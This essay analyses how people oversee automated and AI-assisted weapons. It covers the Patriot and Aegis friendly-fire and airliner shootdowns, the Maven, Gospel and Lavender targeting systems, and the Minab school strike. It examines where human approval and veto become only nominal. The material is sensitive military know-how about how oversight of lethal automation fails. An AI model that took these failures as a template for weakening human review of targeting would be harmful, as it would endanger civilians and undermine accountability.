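A commander could judge this better if someone in her unit knew the machine well. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes giving each AI system a handler, as armies do with dogs. A dog handler can't see why a dog acts as it does, but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. On this view, trust in a machine should come more from familiarity than from explanations of how it works.

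The handler would join the system while it is still in training and try to trick or break it. In the field she would decide when it is safe to use, and afterwards she would help find faults and have a say in any retraining. This would also make clear who is responsible for what the system does. An officer could order a strike, but the handler would have to refuse to use the system if she thought it would endanger too many civilians.

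The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues gives some support to the idea of trying to break the system. Students who had seen their aid fail early on were much better at catching a later error. But familiarity doesn't always bring good judgement. The Army aviators used automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% accurate, though they had only minutes to learn it. A handler would have months. It would be worth testing whether that is enough by asking handlers to predict when their systems will fail and comparing their predictions with those of newcomers.

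Wood discusses several ways in which machines differ from dogs. People can become too attached to machines. One bomb disposal soldier ran about 50 metres under machine gun fire to recover a robot, even though robots are sent to keep soldiers out of danger. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software, which can be loaded into one replaceable vehicle after another. Handlers could then lose a vehicle without losing the software they know. But an update could change the software's behaviour overnight, and the handler's instincts would still be based on the old version.

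Handlers would also be expensive. Much of the appeal of uncrewed vehicles is that one person can supervise several, and giving each system its own handler would remove that saving. One handler could look after several vehicles running the same software, but would then have too little time to watch any of them closely, as the operators in the experiments did.

Shared software creates a further danger because one fault can affect every machine in a network at once. Wood concludes that machines need even closer attention from their handlers than dogs do. However, close attention to one machine may not reveal a rare fault. If a fault appears in one mission out of 500, a handler who has worked with the system on 100 missions has only an 18% chance of having seen it. If ten handlers with that much experience of the same software report every failure to each other, each has an 86% chance of knowing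 about the fault.

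## Patriot and Aegis: air defence in advisory and automatic modes

The crew of an air defence system may have less than a minute to decide whether a symbol on their screen is right, whereas a handler might have months to learn a machine's faults. The US Army's land-based Patriot and the US Navy's ship-based Aegis track incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptor missiles to them.

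In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each launch (approval mode), while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it (veto mode). Aegis crews can switch on a rule that identifies threatening targets but leaves the firing to the crew, or one that makes the system fire at anything meeting set criteria unless someone stops it.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of the similar Aegis system. They conclude that the Army biased its crews towards the system and the Navy towards the human. The usual explanations of the best-known accidents fit this contrast better than the official inquiries do. The inquiries only partly support the claim that Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets in 2003 because they trusted their system too much. They hardly support the claim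 that the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 because they trusted theirs too little.

### How Patriot came to fire automatically

John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, recounts the history of Patriot's automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft and airliners also fly. Early studies suggested that its automatic rules handled ambiguous cases badly, so the Army told crews not to use the rules when it first fielded Patriot in 1984.

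In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to shoot at Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army emerged from the war confident in the system. It then gave operators less training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

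### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the accident that followed.

A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. The aircraft's flight path met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. Patriot queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the interceptor killed both airmen.

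The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery had also never loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft could answer. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado couldn't have answered in Mode 1 either.

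The crew had few other ways to identify the aircraft. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. As with soldiers' rifle-mounted devices, the lack of a reply didn't prove that the target was an enemy. Waiting would have been the best test, because the inquiry found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

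It is unclear which mode the battery that shot down the Tornado was in. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents an operator confirmed the launch in semi-automatic mode. They must mean the Tornado, since Hawley places the batteries in the F/A-18 shootdown in automatic mode. But Hawley also suggests that automatic mode was the normal practice by then. The British summary describes the crew as deciding to launch and then launching, which fits semi-automatic mode better but isn't conclusive.

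Even if the crew pressed the button, they may not have trusted the classification very much. Suppose that a real missile would kill ten soldiers and a mistaken launch would kill two airmen. Firing would then cause fewer deaths on average than holding fire whenever the chance that the missile is real exceeds one in six, so a crew might fire even if they thought the symbol was probably wrong. The calculation leaves out the option of waiting a few more seconds, but the Army had trained its crews to engage early.

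### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target. Their order in effect added an approval step to a mode in which the system fires unless an operator vetoes the shot.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) cites a summary by Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, of how Patriot units mistook one of the jets for a missile. One battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the track and concluded that the missile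 was heading towards the battery. Each unit's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered a launch, and two interceptors destroyed the jet, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley gives a different account of the order. The officer in charge at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either didn't know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. Beck and colleagues would call this a recognition error, since the officer made the decision to fire without realising it.

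The accounts also differ on what the screen showed. Central Command concluded that operators mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley believes that radar interference created a false track where there was nothing, and that the interceptor then searched with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 nearby. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that the battalion's data recorders weren't working, so it is hard to tell who is right.

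Robert Riggs, a television reporter, lived with the battalion before and during the invasion, and his account shows that its soldiers did not trust Patriot blindly. For weeks, they had seen Patriot show friendly aircraft as missiles, and show missiles where there was nothing. Once, a contractor's employee burst in shouting at them not to shoot. After another unit shot down the first Iraqi missile, one of its soldiers said he had at first wondered whether it was real.

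The track on 2 April looked more convincing than earlier false ones. Several batteries were tracking it, and the system displayed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. Agreement between batteries is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. In a hypothetical example, false tracks are ten times as common as real missiles, and each radar shows a convincing missile for 90% of real missiles and 10% of false tracks.

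| Evidence | Chance that the missile is real |
|---|---|
| One radar shows a convincing missile | 47% |
| Three radars agree, with independent errors | 99% |
| Three radars agree, but one source of interference always affects all three | 47% |

If Hawley is right about the interference, it may have affected several radars at once, in which case the third row would be more accurate. The crew had no quick way to know whether this was happening.

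Officers at another battery, about 100 miles further south, saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 change to a missile. They had more time, so they examined the flight data and held fire despite orders to launch. The next day, the crew that had killed White saw fifteen missiles on its screen. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system enough to do so. These details come from Riggs's unnamed Army sources. If they are accurate, the first crew held fire because it had time to check the data, and the second because a single bad experience had undermined its trust in the system.

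### Separating trust from the other causes

| Possible cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have | Interference probably produced a false missile track |
| Trust | The Army taught crews to trust the system, but nobody measured how far this crew did | Crews already doubted the system but found this track convincing |
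| Training | Crews practised against generic threats and learned little about false alarms | Crews had the same kind of training, and the contractor couldn't reproduce the false tracks for practice |
| Communications | The battery had no direct link to headquarters | Units in Kuwait never heard that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the war |
| Rules and procedures | The rules let the battery fire in self-defence against an apparent anti-radiation missile | An order to make launchers ready was enough to cause a launch |

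Official investigations weighed these causes differently. Central Command attributed the Tornado's loss to its transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy. The panel also blamed poor identification systems and the inability to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

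The classification faults came first. If the criteria had suited Iraq's weapons, the Tornado might never have appeared as a missile, and the crew's trust wouldn't have mattered. Hawley emphasises trust more, but much of his criticism concerns the Army as an institution. Senior officers chose automatic mode, shortened the training and taught crews to rely on the system, so they had given the task to the machine years before any operator saw a particular track.

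### When a veto is only nominal

Mary Cummings, who has studied decision aids for time-critical work, argued that Patriot operators were in control only in name. In a passage that Kahn and colleagues quote, Cummings describes their trust as "unwarranted and uncritical" and adds that "control responsibility is ceded to the machine".

Such trust would make a veto useless even with plenty of time, because the operator would never look for a reason to use it. But a short deadline can make it useless for a sceptical operator too. To stop a wrong launch, she has to notice the track, find evidence that it is misclassified, decide and act before the system fires. Suppose this takes between 10 and 40 seconds, with all times in that range equally likely. If she has 20 seconds, she will finish in time in only a third of cases. In veto mode, the system will then fire at two thirds of the friendly aircraft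 it has misclassified, however little she trusts it.

Approval mode changes which error the operator makes when time runs out. If she approves only launches that she has finished checking, two thirds of real missiles will get through. A crew who expect the missile to land on them are unlikely to accept that, so they may approve launches before they finish checking. Approval then gives them no more real control than the veto does. This may have happened in the Tornado case, if the battery was in semi-automatic mode.

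More time helps only if the operator can find evidence that distinguishes a missile from a friendly aircraft. The southern battery apparently found such evidence in the flight data. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the wider air picture, so extra seconds would have helped them mainly by giving the aircraft's path time to change.

An operator also needs time to understand the situation, especially after a long quiet shift. A general who commanded the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to demand sustained vigilance. He also writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

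Patriot operators can also veto an engagement by aborting the interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case for not doing so. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command later announced that it would not discipline anyone.

### What the Vincennes crew saw and believed

On 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

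| Time (GMT) | What the ship's equipment recorded | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet | Labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile" |
| About 06:50 | A transponder code that airliners use, and one brief military code | Reported an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| About 06:51 | The aircraft at 28 nautical miles, still approaching | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away |
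| About 06:52 | The aircraft climbing through 10,000 feet | Warned it again, but the captain held fire at 20 nautical miles |
| Shortly before 06:54 | The aircraft still climbing | Reported that it was descending towards the ship |
| 06:54:05 | The aircraft above 13,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |

Two missiles hit the airliner within 40 seconds and killed everyone on board, roughly 290 people. Just over seven minutes had passed since the ship first detected the plane. The captain had known of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, while also directing the fight against the gunboats.

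The F-14 label came from a transponder signal. Airliners and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The ship's main radar system received only Mode III from Flight 655, but an operator at a separate console picked up a single Mode II reply with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had set the console to listen at the range of Bandar Abbas, and that setting didn't follow the airliner as it flew away. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground and travelled unusually far because of the weather. The aircraft remained labelled as an F-14 even though the Mode II reply was never received again.

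According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the published schedule for the flight but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule involved two time zones. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the label.

The false reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the console of the man who made them showed a steady climb. Investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack fit what they perceive to that expectation. The Berlin students who misremembered a reading in their aid's favour made a similar mistake under far less pressure.

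The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the altitude on his own console. He later said he had had no reason to doubt his colleagues. Three other members of the crew also believed that the aircraft was descending, but it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently. As with the Patriot radars, their agreement may have added confidence without adding evidence. The captain was following the gunboats on the large display, which couldn't show altitude in real time.

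Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have settled the decision. He wrote that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, and that the crew would have assumed it was hostile even without the F-14 label. But the captain had already held fire once, at 20 nautical miles, because he had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He was evidently still open to new information, so an accurate report of a climb might have made him wait longer.

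### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft and that the crew didn't recognise the information. The Navy's findings confirm that the aircraft was climbing, but not that Aegis identified it as civilian. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and that people still had to make that judgement. The system displayed a Mode III code, which fitted an airliner but didn't rule out a fighter. Crowe wrote that the sensors gave no clear information that the aircraft was not an F-14.

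So Aegis had made no correct identification for the crew to reject. Crowe was defending the captain, though, and may have understated what the evidence showed. The crew of the frigate USS Sides, watching the same aircraft, judged it non-hostile seconds before the launch, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. If so, people could read the evidence correctly without an automatic identification, although Sides was about 18 miles away and wasn't fighting gunboats.

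The Vincennes crew both misused and disused their equipment within a few minutes. They misused it by accepting a transponder reading without checking that it came from the right aircraft. Acting on a spoken report while their consoles showed the correct altitude was disuse, although nobody seems to have decided that the consoles were wrong. The captain and his adviser trusted other people, who had misread or misheard what the system displayed. More trust in Aegis would have helped only if it had led someone to look at the displayed altitude.

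### Army and Navy practice

The services differed in how they prepared crews to use automation. The Army's own board criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Kahn and colleagues contrast this with the Navy, where several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track and can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual also warns that identification equipment may malfunction.

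That manual dates from 1991, so it can't show how the Navy trained the Vincennes crew three years earlier. Its scepticism also doesn't necessarily make a crew more cautious. Under its guidance, a crew must assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct transponder reply comes. A crew following this advice would have treated the Tornado much as the Patriot battery did.

In 1988 the regional command also had a rule that all aircraft coming from Iran were "unknown assumed enemy". Like the criteria that the Army's Patriot software used to identify anti-radiation missiles, this Navy rule was so broad that it put harmless aircraft in a hostile category, even though people, not software, applied it.

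The choice of mode also depends on the target. Flight 655 approached at about 380 knots, whereas a ballistic missile may fly at several times the speed of sound. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts automatic operation against a mass missile attack, in which operators who checked each target could be overwhelmed. The cases of Patriot in 2003 and Vincennes in 1988 therefore differ partly because Patriot was defending against missiles and Vincennes against aircraft.

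On 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, expecting missiles, mistook two F/A-18s returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at them, Task & Purpose reported. They destroyed one jet, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. According to Janes, investigators blamed a lack of joint training between the cruiser and its carrier group, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the naval term for crew members speaking up when they think a colleague is making a mistake.

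Equipment failures also contributed. The ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, according to one account in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, and its data links were unreliable. Seck recounts in *Five minutes of chaos* that commanders saw what was about to happen too late to call off the attack. These failures are much more like those behind the Patriot shootdowns than one would expect from the Navy's reputation for human judgement.

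### What changed afterwards

After the Vincennes shootdown, US Department of Defense reviewers recommended changes to the displays and to how the crew was organised. Crowe wanted the large display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and crews to confirm any important report that arrived just before a launch. Crist promised to correct the rule about aircraft from Iran and suggested testing how stress affects crews. The Navy later ran a research programme on tactical decisions under stress, which studied how the design of the Aegis displays had contributed to the accident.

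The British inquiry into the Tornado led to recommendations that crews test their transponders with a controller after take-off and that the cockpit warn them of every type of transponder failure. These measures would help whether or not a Patriot crew trusted its system.

The US response to the second Patriot shootdown was much more drastic. The Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles at targets that Patriot had to defend. If it had, the Army could have gone from misuse of the system to disuse in less than two weeks. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

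The Army also changed its training. Instructors now include incidents like those of 2003 and teach operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became expert. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, noted in 2005 that realistic tests need friendly aircraft among the simulated targets. Hawley reports that in tests of new Patriot software, crews still make errors like those of 2003, especially when events depart from the script.

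## AI targeting systems in Gaza and Iran

The Patriot crews and the crew of Vincennes each had very little time to judge a single aircraft. A headquarters planning air strikes usually has longer for each target, but its software may propose a thousand targets in a day. A person still approves each strike, but according to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that this approval may not keep people in control.

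When software proposes many targets, its advice amounts to taking over the task once a person's approval no longer depends on whether a proposal is right. Suppose an officer approves 95% of sound proposals and 95% of mistaken ones. She rejects some proposals every day, so the records show a person making decisions, but the share of strikes that are mistakes is the same as if she had approved everything. If she approves 95% of sound proposals and only 20% of mistaken ones, she is using the software for advice. Her review may fail to filter out mistakes because she has no time to check, she sees only the data the software used, or her superiors expect her to agree.

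### From data to strike

The main American targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. According to Airwars, the US military first publicly linked it to particular strikes in February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer said at the time that computer vision had helped find the threats.

Maven had a larger role in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. By then Maven also contained Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

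The table follows a fixed target, such as a building, from the first data to the strike. It combines Klare's description of Maven with the account of US targeting procedure in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

| Stage | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | Stores and combines images, reports and database entries | Classify sites and enter changes, often by hand |
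| Finding objects | Marks possible military objects in images | Confirm or reject the marks |
| Proposing targets | Ranks candidates for attack | Decide which ones to develop |
| Checking | Can compare a record with other data | Vet the intelligence, which is optional in US practice |
| Planning | Matches targets with units and weapons and drafts courses of action | Choose a plan and change it where necessary |
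| Approving | Presents the proposal | Decide whether the target is lawful and worth striking |
| Striking | Guides the missile | Launch it |

People are involved at every stage, but an error at the first stage can pass through all the others. A commander who approves a strike on a "naval facility" usually relies on an analyst's classification, which may be years old.

Approval also combines different judgements. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British doctrine a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or lose the support of local people. Summers argues that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and that allied governments should agree now on which judgements to leave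 to people.

Maven condenses hours or days of strike planning into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to cut the time needed for targeting by a factor of 100, with 20 people performing about as well as a cell of more than 2,000 had during the 2003 Iraq war. The factor probably describes labour saved rather than faster strikes, since 2,000 is 100 times 20.

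These savings are in preparing strikes, and checking whether a building is still a barracks may not be any faster. A staff of 20 also has fewer people who might happen to know that something is wrong.

Maven's accuracy is less well documented. According to Air Force Times, in 2024 the system correctly identified about 60% of objects, and less than 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. It may have improved in the two years since. The figures also measure only how well the system recognises objects in images, and a program that recognises every building may still fail to identify what people use it for.

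### Gospel and Lavender

Israel used two systems to propose targets in Gaza during the war that began in October 2023. Gospel mainly proposed buildings and other structures, and Lavender proposed people. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in a 2023 interview that Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system had produced 100 in a day.

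Much of the public evidence on Lavender comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an April 2024 article in *+972 Magazine*. They said the software scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and early in the war marked as many as 37,000 people. A manual check of a sample found that about 90% of the marks were correct. According to the officers, the army then let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

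The Israeli military denied this account. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

*What is Human in Judgment?* also disputes the reports of very brief checks. A footnote calls them "likely incorrect" and attributes the outcomes to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted as part of the rules of engagement. It cites a 2024 Washington Post investigation but gives no review times of its own.

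Both explanations can be true. Commanders can accept a list that is 90% correct, and reviewers can then spend 20 seconds on each name. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there. Confirming that a target is a man would catch a few of these mistakes, but it would not clear a male civil defence worker whose phone use resembles a militant's.

The reply also changes what kind of decision the commanders made. A commander who accepts a confidence level makes one judgement that covers thousands of people, much like someone who allocates a task to automation. This may be a more deliberate choice than an analyst's hurried approval, and it makes the commander clearly responsible for the error rate. But it doesn't show that anyone weighed the evidence about a particular person. That would require the independent examinations the Israeli military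 describes. Its records of how long analysts spent on each name and how often they rejected one would be better evidence of those examinations than either side's statements.

If the 20-second account is right, a lack of staff seems unlikely to fully explain such short checks. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each it takes about 12,300 hours, which 50 analysts working 40 hours a week could do in just over six weeks. An army at war may not want to wait that long, and people move in the meantime, but not waiting would be a decision to put speed ahead of checking.

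### How many targets a staff can check

The average time available for each check is

reviewers × minutes each reviewer works ÷ (proposals × checks per proposal).

The next table uses an invented staff of 20 reviewers who each spend ten hours a day on checks. Each proposal gets one check. The last column gives the number of reviewers needed if a proper check takes 45 minutes, which is also an invented figure.

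| Proposals per day | Minutes available for each | Reviewers needed for 45-minute checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 240 | 4 |
| 200 | 60 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 75 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 225 |

Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, and US forces hit more than 3,000 in the first days, according to The Decoder. These totals don't show how long anyone spent on each target. Analysts could have checked a fixed target such as a naval base months before the war, but they may have less than an hour to check a truck-mounted missile launcher before it moves.

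At 1,000 proposals a day, the 20 reviewers can properly check only 266. The commander can strike fewer targets, find more reviewers or accept that most proposals will get a brief look or none. In the last case, the number of mistakes found depends heavily on which proposals the reviewers choose to check. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 proposals are mistakes and that a proper check catches a mistake 80% of the time. If the reviewers choose 266 proposals at random, they will find about four mistakes. If they choose those with the oldest records or the closest homes and schools, and 12 of the mistakes are among them, they will find about ten.

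This sorting would be a good use of software. The reviewers would then depend on the software to flag the proposals that need attention, as the operator of several uncrewed vehicles does. They could guard against its errors by also checking a random sample of the rest.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Iranian officials counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Other counts are slightly higher, and Klare puts the number at over 170.

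The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was once inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show that a wall went up to separate them between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. Just Security reports that video from the same day shows an American Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base, and that experts found missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk.

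A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Trump administration rejected the report as not credible, according to a State Department official quoted by CNN. The Pentagon had not published its own investigation by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections.

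Several news organisations have independently reported that old intelligence led to the strike. Officers at Central Command produced the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Futurism. The Los Angeles Times found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, according to The Decoder. But the tool was not connected to the official target database, and nobody updated the entry, even though people reviewed the building several times.

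There is much less evidence about AI's part in the strike. In March, Central Command declined to tell The Washington Post (2026) whether AI had a role. The military investigation was examining whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, while Semafor's sources blamed people. In October, retired general David Petraeus said that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the investigation.

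According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported in October, citing people involved in the internal review, that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven then recommended it for attack, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about their role.

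If these sources are right, Maven contributed by recommending the site, but it repeated an error already in the records. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify such failures without creating the faulty intelligence. Maven's recommendation could have looked like confirmation of the database entry when it only repeated that entry. The Patriot batteries had a similar problem if one source of interference misled all their radars.

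It is also unclear whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The Revolutionary Guard base was an obvious target, and planners working by hand from the same database might well have listed the school too. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. Maven would have made the difference if its speed or apparent reliability had led someone to skip a comparison they would otherwise have made, but nobody has publicly established that this happened. The outdated record is a well-supported cause, but the claim that Maven contributed rests on unnamed sources, and how much it contributed is unknown.

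Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. Reporters haven't established whether Central Command used the optional vetting process for the school.

More automation might have prevented the strike. The school had a website and was active on social media, so a program that compared targets with public information could have warned someone. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Such a check is useful if it uses different data from the original recommendation. But many schools have no website, and officers would have to remember that the lack of a warning doesn't prove there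 are no children in a building.

### Trials of AI-generated battle plans

Software can also propose what to do about a target, as Maven does when it drafts courses of action. In its 2025 DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), the US Air Force tested such software with battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation.

According to the Air Force, software in the second experiment gave recommendations in less than ten seconds, and two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems. In the third experiment, people took about 19 minutes to produce solutions, and 48% of their solutions were viable and tactically valid. The software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best program's solutions met the same standard.

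The third result is impressive, but it compares the best program with the battle managers as a group. The best team of people presumably also did better than 48%. A viable plan also isn't necessarily a good one, since it may use more aircraft or fuel than the goal requires.

If the figures hold in combat, only 3% of the best program's plans would be unworkable, compared with 52% of the plans people made themselves. A battle manager would therefore usually be right to accept the program's plan after a quick look, and short review times do not prove misuse. They are a greater worry in target selection, because a workable plan may still destroy a school.

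The number of options is also a problem. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 for each problem. A battle manager who spent five seconds on every option for one problem would need 25 minutes, longer than people took to make their own plans. In practice she has to let software choose a few to show her, which hands much of the decision to the software. She would need to know what criteria it uses to rank the plans, and whether the ranking gives factors such as the crews' safety as much weight as she would.

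### Automation bias, orders and quotas

Bloomberg's sources said that American staff at Central Command had too much confidence in Maven, which suggests automation bias. Abraham's sources, by contrast, said that the Israeli army had permitted them to adopt Lavender's lists and that superiors pressed them for more targets. An officer in that position might distrust the software and approve its proposals anyway.

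A quota can force a reviewer to approve targets she knows are wrong, and training in automation bias would not prevent those errors. For example, if software proposes 110 targets, 20 of them mistakes, and a unit has orders to deliver 100, a reviewer who recognises every mistake would find only 90 correct targets. She would have to include ten wrong ones to meet the quota.

The causes call for different remedies. An army could find out which cause applies by inserting known mistakes into exercises and changing one condition at a time.

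| Why a reviewer approves a mistaken target | What would reduce such approvals in an exercise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| She relies on the software instead of the evidence | Having to judge the evidence before seeing the recommendation | Training that includes failures of the software |
| She has too little time | Fewer proposals per reviewer | More reviewers or fewer strikes |
| Her information is wrong | Newer images or another source | Better records and independent checks |
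| Her superiors want her to approve | Removing the quota | Different orders, and protection for people who refuse |

Existing experiments mostly concern the first cause. West Point cadets seldom followed wrong AI advice, but no superior was waiting for them to agree, and they could inspect the aircraft themselves. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how they would behave in a targeting cell with a daily quota.

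Several causes can also operate together. A headquarters that cuts its civilian-harm staff leaves the remaining reviewers with less time and information, and they may rely on software because they have nothing else. Lawfare blames the Defense Department's process for selecting targets for Minab, not its use of AI. This explanation fits the reports of disconnected databases and optional vetting better than individual bias alone does. But a bad process doesn't rule out individual bias, and Bloomberg's sources described both.

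Adding another person to the process doesn't reliably solve the problem. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. She gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy can justify this with a long record of launches, each with an obvious result, but a targeting staff may not learn for months, if ever, that a building it destroyed was a school.

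### What the rules cover

US policy treats a machine that proposes a target differently from one that attacks it. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks, which covers much of what Patriot and Aegis do in their automatic modes.

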